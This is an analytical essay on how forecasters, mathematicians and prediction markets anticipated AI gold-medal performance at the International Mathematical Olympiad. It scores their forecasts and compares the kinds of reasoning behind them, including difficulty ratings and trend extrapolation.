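After July 2025, mathematicians mostly turned to discussing what an olympiad gold would mean for research. Buzzard didn't expect machines that solve IMO problems to be useful to researchers. He told the Lean community that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". He had no opinion on whether AI would get from school techniques to modern research, which he called a big open question. Jiang disagreed about the machines' usefulness, because a researcher can often reduce a confusion to a small, self-contained question.

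Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, was much more optimistic. He thought mathematicians were less than a year away from using AI to solve open research problems, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. His forecast was about right. Kontorovich reported that by July 2026 GPT had found a counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture on its own. The conjecture limits how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. A week later, mathematicians used ideas from the counterexample to settle a different problem.

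Jung also fits TBPN Digest's description of the mathematician who predicted that AI would take a decade to solve problem 6. If they are the same person, he was about right on research and badly wrong on the olympiad within the same month.

Terence Tao's forecasts were mixed as well. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI asked him and three others when AI would automate mathematical research. Tao thought AI was very unlikely to do research unassisted within three to four years and expected a long period of collaboration first. The unit distance result suggests his timeline was too long, although finding one counterexample is only a small part of what researchers do. Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake humans at research in about ten years, with a range from one year to a hundred, so it is too early to judge his forecast.

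Tao's prediction about collaboration fared better. He had predicted AI collaborations in research-level mathematics by 2026, according to TwinMind's summary of a June 2025 interview. OpenAI's *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (2026) reported that in March 2026 he was using AI for more mathematical tasks than a year earlier. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, he asked his audience to assume that AI would soon do "a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks", according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He meant this as a starting point for discussing what mathematicians should value, and it is too vague to grade.

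Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year. In July 2025 Marcus called this "pure fantasy" in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*. Schmidt's phrase is too vague to judge his forecast clearly, but Marcus's denial seems to have held up less well. In August 2026 Gowers described AI's new research results as "extraordinarily impressive", according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. Most of the famous results were counterexamples, which a model can find by guessing repeatedly, but Gowers added that language models could also prove difficult statements.

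In the Sequoia interview, Wei said that the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize for each, were "still very far away", but he gave no date for any of them. He said that a strong student spends an hour and a half on an IMO problem and a researcher perhaps 1,500 hours on a research problem, while whole fields of mathematicians have spent lifetimes on the Millennium problems.

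The mathematician Daniel Litt was more careful about one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he denied that the IMO result put an AI proof of it "clearly on the horizon". He listed obstacles to research by AI, such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but said some or all of them might soon disappear. He did not say how long a proof would take.

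### How far to trust each group

People usually discount optimistic forecasts from AI companies, which gain customers and investors from them. Altman's forecast is the only clear case here of a company leader promising slightly too much. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff who made the table's other forecasts all expected success later than it came. But Altman was speaking to the public beforehand, while the others were mostly recalling private doubts after a success, so their caution doesn't offset his optimism. It is still reasonable to discount public promises, but not to assume that a company's researchers privately know when the next advance will come.

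Mathematicians had no product to sell and were better able to judge whether a proof deserved its marks. Their knowledge of the contest was less useful for predicting when AI would succeed. Buzzard and Myers knew what made IMO problems hard for people and for Lean, but this was little help in predicting how quickly language models would improve. Selsam knew both subjects, and he predicted the successful method after looking at the trend in language models.

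These forecasts do not give a reliable error rate for either group, because people do not quote forecasts at random. Wei made two of the five late forecasts in the table, and people repeat them mostly because he later led the project that proved him wrong and was candid about his mistakes. But Jiang's accurate forecast was one post in a specialist forum.

People also exaggerate memorable mistakes when they repeat them. TBPN Digest reported that Wei had predicted in 2021 that AI would not beat the IMO by July 2025. He had actually forecast a score of 30% on MATH, a much easier test, and was wrong by a different margin. The same article attributed to Tao the complaint that OpenAI's early announcement was "rude and inappropriate". The words came from Myers, who was relaying the general feeling of the IMO's jury and coordinators after a conversation at the closing party.

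## Predictions drawn from measured performance

Mathematicians and company staff mostly forecast from a general impression of how hard olympiad problems are for a computer. A forecaster can instead list the problems that AI systems have already solved and estimate how many problems on the next paper will resemble them. Greg Burnham did this in a preview for Epoch AI in July 2025, just before that year's IMO. He gave probabilities for particular outcomes and explained how he reached them, so readers can see where his reasoning went wrong.

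### Burnham's forecasts for 2025

Burnham treated specialised systems and language models separately. He thought AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had been a bit unlucky in 2024 to face two hard combinatorics problems. Eight of the previous ten papers had at least one such problem, but only three had two. On a more typical paper, the same systems might solve five problems by "grinding", his term for long, mechanical case-by-case work. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold, almost all of it from the possibility of a paper that suited grinding, and a 5% chance of impressing him with its creativity.

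He based his forecast for language models on the 2025 US olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO. Public models could solve problems 1 and 4, the two easy ones. They also picked up an occasional point elsewhere, which he attributed to luck after reading some of their answers. Google had announced that Deep Think, then unreleased, had solved problem 2 as well. He concluded that a language model might solve four IMO problems if both medium ones were of a familiar type, but perhaps only two if both needed creativity. He had given OpenAI's o4-mini 100 attempts at problem 5 from the 2024 IMO, which needed creativity, and it never solved it.

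| Burnham's forecast | Probability | What happened | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof reaches gold, provided that Google publishes a result for it | 70% | Google published none | None, or 0.5 if another formal system counts |
| AlphaProof shows creativity, on the same condition | 5% | Google published no result | None |
| At least one language model solves three problems | 60% | OpenAI's and Google's solved five | 0.7 |
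| A language model solves problem 3 or 6, or finds a creative solution | 5% | Both solved problem 3 | 4.3 |

Burnham anticipated that Google might publish only an impressive result, so he described the first forecast as an estimate of what its best system of this kind could do. Nobody outside Google knows what that system could do in July 2025. But he also thought his reasoning broadly applied to any system built to write formal proofs. Harmonic's system, which used Lean, solved five problems, so 70% was a good forecast if it is taken to cover all such systems.

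The 60% forecast can be graded more harshly. Burnham added that three solutions would mean a bronze or silver medal, and the language models reached gold level. He gave no separate probability for a language model reaching gold, but a system that solves five of the six problems must solve problem 3 or problem 6. His last forecast therefore gave at most a 5% chance to the five complete solutions that two companies announced later that month. He was right that an AI gold was likely, when Manifold traders put it at about 40%, but wrong about which kind of system would win it.

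### How hard the 2025 problems were

On 7 August Burnham reviewed the results, also for Epoch AI. He argued that the gold-level scores showed little about AI progress because of the particular problems on the exam. He cited ratings from the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), on which Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates how hard each problem is for well-trained contestants.

The ratings in Chen's *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) go up in steps of 5. A 5 is the easiest problem that could appear at the IMO. A 25 is the lowest rating at which members of the strongest teams might conceivably struggle. A 40 is too hard for the medium position on a paper, and no country should get full marks on it. A 50 is "brutal", and probably only about five students or fewer would solve it. Chen calls the ratings personal opinions and advises readers not to take them seriously.

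The next table lists the ratings, Burnham's reading of the AI proofs, and *MathArena*'s test scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best public model at the time of the contest.

| Problem | Subject | MOHS rating | Gemini 2.5 Pro, average points out of 7 | How the gold-level systems did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 1.0 | Solved it with a lot of extra algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 0.0 | Solved it by long calculation |
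| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 5.0 | Took the same direct route as people |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 3.3 | Took the same direct route as people |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 4.0 | Took the same direct route as people |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0.0 | Did not find the right answer |

Five of the six problems had ratings of 25 or less, which had happened only once since 2000, in 2001. The sixth had a rating of 50, which Chen had given to only two other IMO problems in that period. A system that could solve everything up to 25 and nothing harder would therefore have scored 35, the same as a much better system that could solve everything up to 45.

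The students' results support the ratings. In *Maxproof*, a discussion started by ilreb (2026), a participant quoted a blog post that had checked Burnham's account against the official averages. By average score, the 2025 problem 3 was by far the easiest problem 3 or 6 since 2000, and problem 6 was the fourth hardest. The most common score among the students was also 35 points, which 46 of them received.

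Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. An obvious first guess is 4,048, but far fewer tiles are enough, and proving that no smaller number works is even harder than finding the minimum. According to Marcus, only six of the 630 students solved the problem. In June 2026 a system called MaxProof solved the other five problems, but a participant in the discussion that ilreb started pointed out that it scored zero on this one, although solutions had been public for almost a year.

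Problem 3, by contrast, concerns a function that satisfies a divisibility condition for every pair of positive whole numbers. Substituting primes into the condition, a natural thing to try, gives most of the solution. Burnham thought all five solved problems had something of this "just do what's obvious" character.

He also found a step in problem 1 that people and language models can handle very differently. Contestants have to cover a triangle of points with lines. Once they see that one line must run along a side of the triangle, they can remove that line and its points, which leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution does this in a sentence, while Google's and OpenAI's systems needed paragraphs of algebra, which Burnham attributed to a lack of spatial intuition.

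### What the ratings leave out

Judging by Chen's ratings, Burnham's 5% forecast was too low even on the evidence he had. In 6 of the 25 contests from 2000 to 2024, Chen gave a rating of 30 or less to problem 3 or problem 6, the two "hard" positions. Deep Think had already solved a US olympiad problem with a rating of 30. So there was about a 24% chance that problem 3 or problem 6 would be no harder than one a language model had solved. To arrive at 5%, a forecaster has to assume that the model would solve such a problem only about a fifth of the time and would never solve a harder one. Burnham had warned that the paper's difficulty could make a medal misleading, but he seems to have treated problem 3 as hard because of its position.

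In his review, he argued that AI systems could already solve problems like the first five, but he was combining the abilities of different systems. AlphaGeometry could solve geometry problems harder than problem 2, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on problem 2, and no public language model that MathArena tested before August averaged more than 0.3 points on it. None of those models solved problem 1 either, although it was the easiest on the paper for people. OpenAI's model was a general language model, so its solutions to these two problems were a larger advance than the MOHS ratings imply.

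The ratings also don't rank problems by their difficulty for AI. In 2024 AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 and failed one rated 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on problem 3, which had the highest rating of the five problems that the gold-level systems solved.

Burnham did credit the 2025 systems with one real accomplishment, reliability. They could submit only one solution per problem, and they wrote five proofs with no logical gaps. He thought this success could matter in other fields where experts recognise good work but can't write down a test for it.

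### Low scores from public models

MathArena tested public models on the 2025 problems within days of the exam. For each problem, a model wrote 32 candidate proofs, judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament and submitted the winner. Each model did this four times per problem, and human judges marked the submitted proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3 points out of 42, or just under 32%. OpenAI's o3 averaged 7.0, o4-mini 6.0, xAI's Grok 4 5.0 and DeepSeek-R1 2.9. GPT-5, released in August, later averaged 16.0, and its 24 answers cost about $200.

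*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* noted that, one day before OpenAI announced a score of 35 points, some observers were treating these results as proof that AI was still poor at mathematics. The earlier scores were accurate, but they measured models that companies had released months before. Sam Altman said after the contest that OpenAI did not plan to release a model with gold-level ability "for many months", according to a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If the delay is usually about that long, a test of public models shows how capable the best private ones were some months earlier.

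The tests also suggested that more computing would help. One of the judges estimated from some of the raw proofs that the models would probably have scored below 10% without the tournament. Writing 32 proofs and choosing among them may therefore have at least tripled Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. According to Sequoia Capital, OpenAI's team also relied partly on more thinking time. Burnham mentioned a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who reported getting gold-level performance from Gemini 2.5 Pro by adding software around it, with no further training. That test came after the solutions were public, so it is weaker evidence than the companies' results.

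MathArena's staff had interpreted the scores more carefully. They wrote that the remaining faults on problems 4 and 5 were "relatively minor logical issues" and that models could improve a lot soon if developers fixed them. A score of 3 out of 7 may come from a model that could not finish the problem or from one that was a few repairs away from a complete proof, and someone has to read the proof to tell which.

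Burnham had read many such proofs and still gave language models little chance of solving five problems. His evidence was also about public models, except for Google's announcement about Deep Think. He expected only gradual progress over the next few months.

### A harder paper in 2026

The 2026 paper, unlike the 2025 one, could show what AI could do with problems rated between 25 and 50. Chen's ratings for the 2026 problems do not seem to be available, so the scores of strong national teams are the best substitute. The US team came second and the UK team equal eighth. The table gives the points each team's six members earned on each problem, using results from the IMO and the British Mathematical Olympiad.

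| 2026 problem | US team, out of 42 | UK team, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 28 | 19 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 |
| 4 | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | 38 | 41 |
| 6 | 30 | 11 |

Chen writes that problems rated 30 or higher often cause trouble for the top ten countries. By that standard, problems 2, 3 and 6 were probably all at least 30. The gold cutoff also fell from 35 to 29. Scores are only a rough guide to difficulty, because students work on three problems in one sitting and a hard one can leave too little time for the next. In 2017 the average score on problem 3 was 0.042 out of 7, but Chen rated it no harder than problem 2, on which students had spent most of their time. Problems 2 and 3 were again on the same day in 2026, so problem 3 may have been easier than the British scores suggest.

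Several AI models solved all three of these problems, including at least one on which the obvious approach fails. In problem 3, one player marks cuts on a stick, a second player marks more, and then they take turns choosing pieces. Contestants had to find the largest share that the first player can guarantee. *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026) describes a common plan for the second player, which is to take the two longest pieces repeatedly and either halve the longer one or cut it to match the other. Chen gives a stick on which all 32 ways of carrying out this plan fail.

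A correct argument compares all possible groups of the first player's pieces. There are so many groups that two must have nearly the same total length, and the second player can then cut those two groups so that their pieces match. This argument is closer to what Burnham meant by creativity than anything in the first five problems of 2025. An AI model might still have found its proof by trying a very large number of ideas, and someone would have to study the proofs to find out.

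The 2026 scores don't refute Burnham's review, because they show only that AI could solve hard problems by July 2026, not that it could a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Math competitions* gives some evidence that it couldn't. After the 2025 contest, Epoch AI tested the public version of Deep Think on problems 5 and 6 from 2024, rated 35 and 40. The model solved neither in ten attempts at each. The gold-level version might have done better, since it scored 83% on the 2025 contest and the public version scored 61%.

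If models lacked the ability in July 2025, they gained it within twelve months. Burnham had allowed for that in his preview, where he wrote "Maybe next year" about language models solving harder problems or showing creativity. He later wrote that "we didn't learn much" and that the failure on problem 6 ruled out "extremely rapid progress", but he did not say that hard problems would take years.

### Extrapolating time horizons

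After the 2025 results, some people argued online that a simple trend would have predicted them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. It also reports a stricter version for 80% success. The argument used the stricter version and went as follows:

1. OpenAI's o3 had an 80% time horizon of 20 minutes on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software.
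2. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier. Companies have new models about six months before the public does, so the best private model should be nine months ahead of o3.
3. The horizon doubles about every four months in machine learning, and perhaps every three months in mathematics, where answers are easier to check.
4. Nine months is three doublings, which takes the horizon from 20 minutes to 40, 80 and then 160.
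5. IMO contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, and gold in 2025 required 35 of 42 points, or 83%.

A model that succeeds 80% of the time on 160-minute tasks should therefore have a good chance of gold, though this conclusion is less certain than it looks. If the model has an independent 80% chance of solving each of six problems, it will solve at least five about 66% of the time. The 90 minutes per problem is also only an average, since strong students finish the easy problems quickly and spend much longer on the hard ones.

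Several of the inputs are guesses, which is the larger difficulty. The table gives the horizon the same method predicts under other assumptions about the doubling time and the private model's lead over o3.

| Doubling time | 3 months ahead | 9 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 minutes | 160 minutes | 320 minutes |
| 4 months | 34 minutes | 95 minutes | 160 minutes |
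| 7 months | 27 minutes | 49 minutes | 66 minutes |

The predicted horizon varies by a factor of 12. It exceeds 90 minutes in four of the nine cases, so someone who already knew about the gold could easily choose inputs that yield a forecast of gold. A sceptic in the same discussion called this after-the-fact "wiggling".

Another participant used the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. Deep Think had scored about 50% on the US olympiad in May 2025. The tasks a model completes half the time are about four times as long as those it completes 80% of the time, so going from 50% to 80% on the same problems should take two doublings in task length, or six months. July was only two months later, so gold would have looked unlikely.

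Critics also objected to applying a trend from software to olympiad problems. The defenders replied that METR's data suggested longer horizons and faster doubling in mathematics than in software, which would make the extrapolation too cautious, if anything. One participant said they had predicted the gold from METR's research but gave no date or probability, so that forecast can't be scored.

The idea of measuring problems by human time had at least one earlier test, the 2023 estimate on LessWrong that GPT-5 would be at IMO level. That estimate used even rougher numbers, but it was published more than two years before the result. The method therefore seems reasonable for estimating roughly when AI will reach a given level. It isn't precise enough to choose between July 2025 and July 2026, and most of the bets depended on that difference.

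### Programming and the next IMO

Forecasting programming contests required less extrapolation than forecasting mathematics olympiads. After OpenAI published o3's score on the 2024 IOI tasks in February 2025, a forecaster only had to assume that newer models would be at least as good and that the 2025 tasks would not be much harder. Forecasters of the 2025 IMO had no equivalent result, because six months before the contest no company had announced a gold-level score by a language model on the 2024 paper.

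In August 2025, Manifold's *How many points above the gold cutoff* gave a 90% chance that the best AI at the 2026 IMO would at least reach the cutoff, a 59% chance that it would beat it by 9 or more points, and a 30% chance that it would beat it by 12 or more. Only nine traders had taken part. The best models scored 42 and the cutoff was 29, a margin of 13 points, which gives the 30% forecast a log score of 1.7 bits, where 0 is perfect.

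Even that margin depended heavily on the students' scores. With a cutoff of 35, as in 2025, full marks would have put an AI only 7 points ahead. A trader certain of a perfect score would still have needed to estimate the chance of a cutoff of 30 or lower before buying shares in the highest category.

Some forecasters also started from the wrong score. In February 2026 a bot on Manifold argued that a 68% chance of full marks might be slightly high because AI would need a "massive jump" from 28 points. The bot had mistaken Google DeepMind's 2024 score for the 2025 result. The best systems scored 35 in 2025, which left them one problem short of full marks rather than two.

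## Which kinds of reasoning held up

Between November 2021 and July 2025, people put the chance of an AI gold at the IMO by the end of 2025 at from 2.3% to 91%. The table puts these forecasts on one scale, and its last column gives the score each would have received if AI had missed gold.

| Date | Forecaster | What had to happen | Probability | Log score (bits) | Score if no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
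| November 2021 | Paul Christiano, before he reviewed past papers | Gold by the end of 2025 | Under 4% | 4.6 or more | 0.06 or less |
| February 2022 | Christiano | Gold in 2022–2025 by an AI built before the contest | 8% | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| February 2022 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Capability exists by the end of 2025 | 16% | 2.6 | 0.25 |
| February 2022 | A LessWrong reader | Same bet | 30% | 1.7 | 0.51 |
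| February 2022 | Manifold, after Christiano's trade | Either man acknowledges success | 40% | 1.3 | 0.74 |
| October 2022 | Superforecasters | Gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 0.03 |
| October 2022 | Domain experts | Gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 3.5 | 0.13 |
| Early 2023 | LessWrong contributor who bet $500 | Gold "by 2026" | 50% or more | 1.0 or less | 1.00 or more |
| January 2025 | Manifold | Gold at the 2025 contest | 77% | 0.4 | 2.12 |
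| February 2025 | Manifold | Either man acknowledges success | 91% | 0.1 | 3.47 |
| Spring 2025 | Manifold | Gold at the 2025 contest | 52% | 0.9 | 1.06 |
| About May 2025 | An OpenAI researcher | Gold at the 2025 contest | Under 33% | 1.6 or more | 0.58 or less |
| Early July 2025 | Manifold | Either man acknowledges success | 45% | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Early July 2025 | Manifold | Gold at the 2025 contest | 38% | 1.4 | 0.69 |

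The rows don't all describe the same event. Christiano's 8% covered four contests, and the later prices covered only one. In comments on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the LessWrong contributor mentioned training a system for the 2026 contest. If that contest counted, the contributor may have thought a gold in 2025 was less than 50% likely. The table leaves out the real-money markets and the Metaculus question on open-source AI because a closed model could not satisfy them.

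All the rows are scored on a single outcome, so the scores are not a ranking of skill. If AI had missed gold, the superforecasters would have had the best score in the table and the February 2025 price the worst. The forecasts' dates also matter, since traders in 2025 had seen AlphaProof and the superforecasters had not. But forecasts did not always improve as the contest approached. Manifold traders scored worse in July 2025 than in January.

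### Seven arguments and how they fared

| Reasoning | Who relied on it | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is hard for people is hard for machines | Christiano at first | About 1% for gold in 2024 | A poor guide to dates |
| Gold needs formal proofs or a specialised system | Greg Burnham of Epoch AI; many Manifold traders | 70% for AlphaProof, at most 5% for a language model | Wrong about the winner |
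| Little has changed, so little will change | Some superforecasters | 2.3% | Failed here, but works on many other questions |
| A measured trend will continue | Jacob Steinhardt; users of METR's time horizons | Good one-year forecasts of test scores; no dated probability of gold | Good where there was a trend |
| With several attempts, one paper will be easy | Christiano | Raised his forecast from 4% to 8% | Sound, but it left out most of what happened |
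| Companies will spend heavily on a famous target | Christiano, in passing | No separate probability | Mostly right |
| Without a good model, stay uncertain | Yudkowsky | 16% | Helped here, but one event can't settle it |

### Difficulty for people and for machines

After the 2025 contest, a LessWrong commenter suggested why people expect AI to need years to improve a middling test score. People compare a person who would get the current score with one who would get the target score, and estimate the time needed from the gap between them. A student who scores 30% on an IMO paper may never reach 80%. But the commenter thought a 30% score showed that a model could already do the task, so more of the same training should raise its score to the target.

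This explains Christiano's first estimate fairly well, but it is too strong as a forecasting rule. A model can average 30% and still never solve some of the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on problem 3 of the 2025 paper but scored nothing on problems 2 and 6.

How hard people found a problem was also a useful guide in 2025 to whether AI would solve it. OpenAI's and Google's systems solved the five problems that Evan Chen had rated easiest for people and failed on the one he had rated hardest. A forecaster could have used his ratings to predict which problems AI would miss, but not how many months AI would take to solve harder ones.

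Some people avoided the mistake by separating mathematical skill from general intelligence. In the discussion of the 2023 bet, one participant argued that skills which seem to need a lot of general intelligence in people can often be separated from it in machines. Another expected mathematical systems that, like the Go program AlphaGo Zero, would be excellent in their field but incompetent at most real-world tasks. Both had good reason to expect gold fairly soon, and AlphaProof fitted their description, but the systems that reached gold level were language models, which are much more general.

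### The right result from the wrong system

In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a trader expected that the winner "won't be just an LLM" (large language model). In spring 2025 another trader wrote that language models "were never the most likely avenue". Burnham gave the best reason for this view in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025). Companies trained language models mainly on problems with short answers, whereas AlphaProof was designed to write proofs.

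Burnham's premise described the public models well, but OpenAI was already working on a way to train models on proofs. A forecaster who relied on a known weakness therefore also had to estimate how soon somebody would fix it.

The common scoring table gives full credit to anyone who expected gold from a formal prover, because the forecasts didn't specify which kind of system would win. After the contest, TheBayesian argued in *TheBayesian's Shortform* that a gold for Google DeepMind was no surprise, since even its 2024 systems might have reached gold on such an easy exam, but that a gold from an ordinary reasoning model was surprising. By this standard, Burnham's 70% was reasonable and his 5% was a large miss.

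In March 2025, 21 Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of 1 December 2025 for a publicly available language model to win IMO gold, with a quarter of their probability before 27 June. This small group thought a language model more likely than not to reach gold by the end of the year, even if it also had to be available to the public. So a participant in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* who did not believe that anyone had forecast a gold from a language model went too far.

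Formal provers were also a reasonable bet, since Harmonic's system solved five problems in Lean at the same contest. The mistake was to treat them as the only serious route. Suppose a trader in July 2025 had given formal provers and language models each an independent 30% chance of gold. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, compared with a market price of 38%. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because both kinds of system are more likely to succeed on an easier paper, so their results aren't independent.

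### No change, or more of the same change

A forecaster who assumes that nothing will change is right surprisingly often. That assumption was more accurate than individual participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. It works badly when few people have tried a task, as with MATH and the IMO Grand Challenge in 2021.

In his November 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave a more careful rule for predicting progress. He said he would look at how well something works now and how fast it is improving, and that giant jumps would surprise him in fields where many people were making slow, steady progress. Theorem proving was not such a field, so an early gold medal did not contradict his rule.

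The same exchange contains a case where it worked. Yudkowsky had read about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little practice, and thought it might refute Christiano's view. An outside estimate then put the improvement at about fourfold over two years, which both men considered normal. DeepMind also published similar results almost immediately. Yudkowsky conceded the point and blamed himself partly for not considering that exciting news tends to be exaggerated.

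For mathematics, useful trends appeared later. Steinhardt's one-year forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores in 2022 were good. Burnham reasoned similarly about individual proofs. In March 2025, when language models did badly on the US olympiad, he wrote that they already had much of what they needed to solve several of its problems, and that small improvements would probably be enough. Two months later, according to Epoch AI, Google announced that Deep Think had solved one of those problems. He would have done better in July if he had been as optimistic about the next set of problems.

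The claim that METR's time horizons predicted the IMO gold was made after the event, so it is weak evidence for the method. But the discussion *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* also contains a forecast made before the result was known, which is a fairer test. A sceptic asked what the method predicted for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks on which the best score was then 45%. The method's defender answered that it suggested more than 80% by the end of 2025, depending on when companies released new models. The final score was 72.6%, so the forecast was somewhat too optimistic but much closer than assuming no change.

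### Lucky papers and rich companies

Christiano reviewed ten past IMO papers and found two on which he could imagine a machine winning gold. If one paper in five is like that, the chance of at least one such paper in four contests is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. His forecast of 8% therefore implies only about a one in seven chance that a system good enough to win gold on such a paper would exist in time. Most of his doubt was about AI's progress, and he turned out to be wrong about that.

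The calculation also shouldn't treat all four contests as equal chances, because a system that arrives in 2024 can't benefit from an easy paper in 2022. With only two useful attempts, the chance of an easy paper falls to 36%.

Some traders worried that an unlucky choice of problems would hurt AI's chances. In spring 2025 a commenter on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* thought the organisers might choose problems that were hard for AI, such as contrived two-player games. Problem 5 of the 2025 paper was a two-player game, but OpenAI's and Google's systems both solved it.

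The same trader's other main doubt was whether leading companies would invest much in the contest. In 2021, Christiano guessed that a serious attempt by DeepMind or OpenAI would earn an honourable mention and perhaps a bronze, and that the publicity would then lead to a larger effort to finish the job. This is close to what Google DeepMind did between scoring 28 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. OpenAI's effort fits less well, since its team relied on general methods and made its final push in only a couple of months. The IMO was a good way to show off abilities that OpenAI wanted anyway.

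Forecasters underestimated spending too. In 2022, superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 seems to have cost about $60 million.

Traders also inferred too much from companies' silence. One commenter recalled that in the last week before OpenAI's announcement, the price fell from about 50% to 26% because no company had said it was trying. That cut the implied odds by a factor of almost three.

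### What wide uncertainty is worth

Yudkowsky had no detailed model of theorem proving. He told Christiano that "mostly the future is not all that predictable with a few rare exceptions", and this attitude led to his 16% forecast, which earned him one bit of credit.

Saying 16% instead of 8% for such events is a good habit if more than about 12% of them happen. A single success isn't enough to show whether AI milestones happen that often, and Christiano's point from EfficientZero went the other way.

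Wide uncertainty would also have made for a worse forecast of whether an AI that won gold would solve all six problems. In 2021 Christiano thought such an AI would have only a 20% chance of doing so. He suspected that Yudkowsky would say at least 50%, because Yudkowsky expected AI to pass human level more abruptly. The first systems at gold level solved five, so 20% was a better forecast than 50% or higher would have been. Yudkowsky can't be scored on this because he never gave a figure.

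### Mathematics compared with programming

Progress in programming was easier to measure than progress in writing proofs, because a computer can mark contest programs. Even so, the record doesn't clearly show that people forecast programming more accurately.

In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected an AI to win gold at the IOI in January 2026, while Manifold traders gave a 77% chance of an IMO gold by July 2025. So people seem to have expected mathematics to come first, although the two groups were different and answered different questions. AI reached gold level at the IOI in February 2025 under Metaculus' lenient rules, or in August under stricter ones, a few weeks after the IMO. The final Metaculus median was 28 November 2025, almost ten months after the February result and less than four months after the August one.

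Other forecasts about programming were too optimistic about AI. Sam Altman hoped that an AI would be the top-ranked competitive programmer by the end of 2025, which was slightly early. That August, Manifold traders gave OpenAI a 32% chance of a perfect IOI score, and its system finished sixth. In mathematics, nearly all the mistaken forecasts made before July 2025 predicted AI's success too late. But there were far fewer forecasts about programming contests, and hardly any about the ICPC, where AI's win was the most complete.

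How a test was marked seems to have affected the accuracy of forecasts more than its subject did. People forecast scores on mathematics tests with short, checkable answers quite well once they had a few earlier scores to extrapolate. The olympiad required a new kind of training as well as more of the old kind, and forecasters could see little sign of that in public scores.

### The case against "everyone was too slow"

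Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress for the rest of the year. Most worked in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
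| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
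| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, three were too low and two were too high. The respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, so the results don't show that forecasters in general had stopped underestimating the speed of AI progress. Optimism about AI doesn't guarantee accuracy, since respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the test results no better than the others.

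Those who forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified argued that companies were working hard on that test and that scores rise quickly once they start to climb. The same arguments would have produced a very accurate IMO forecast. On Cybench, many respondents forecast too low a score because they thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that drew attention to the dangers of their models. The silence before the IMO misled traders in much the same way.

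Judging forecasters only by events that happened is also misleading. Any probability below 100% for such an event looks too low in hindsight, so a list of AI's successes will always make forecasters look too slow. If someone gives well-judged 8% chances to 20 independent events, there is an 81% chance that at least one happens, and critics can then quote that forecast. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano judged that progress had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. A surprise of that size should happen about one time in ten, so it doesn't show that his view was badly wrong.

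Selection can't explain everything, because the Forecasting Research Institute chose its four AI tests in 2022, before anyone knew the results, and AI did better than expected on all of them. Hypermind's forecasters were also much too low on MATH and MMLU. Forecasts of language models' test scores made in 2021 and 2022 really were too cautious. By 2025, forecasters had several years of fast progress to extrapolate from, and their errors were more mixed.

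Hindsight can make those early errors look less excusable than they were. One commenter on TheBayesian's post first agreed that a gold from a language model was slightly surprising. After working through the time-horizon calculation and finding that it allowed for a gold, the commenter concluded that the result "wasn't much of a surprise at all". Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had built o3 eight or nine months before releasing it, which changes one of the calculation's main inputs.

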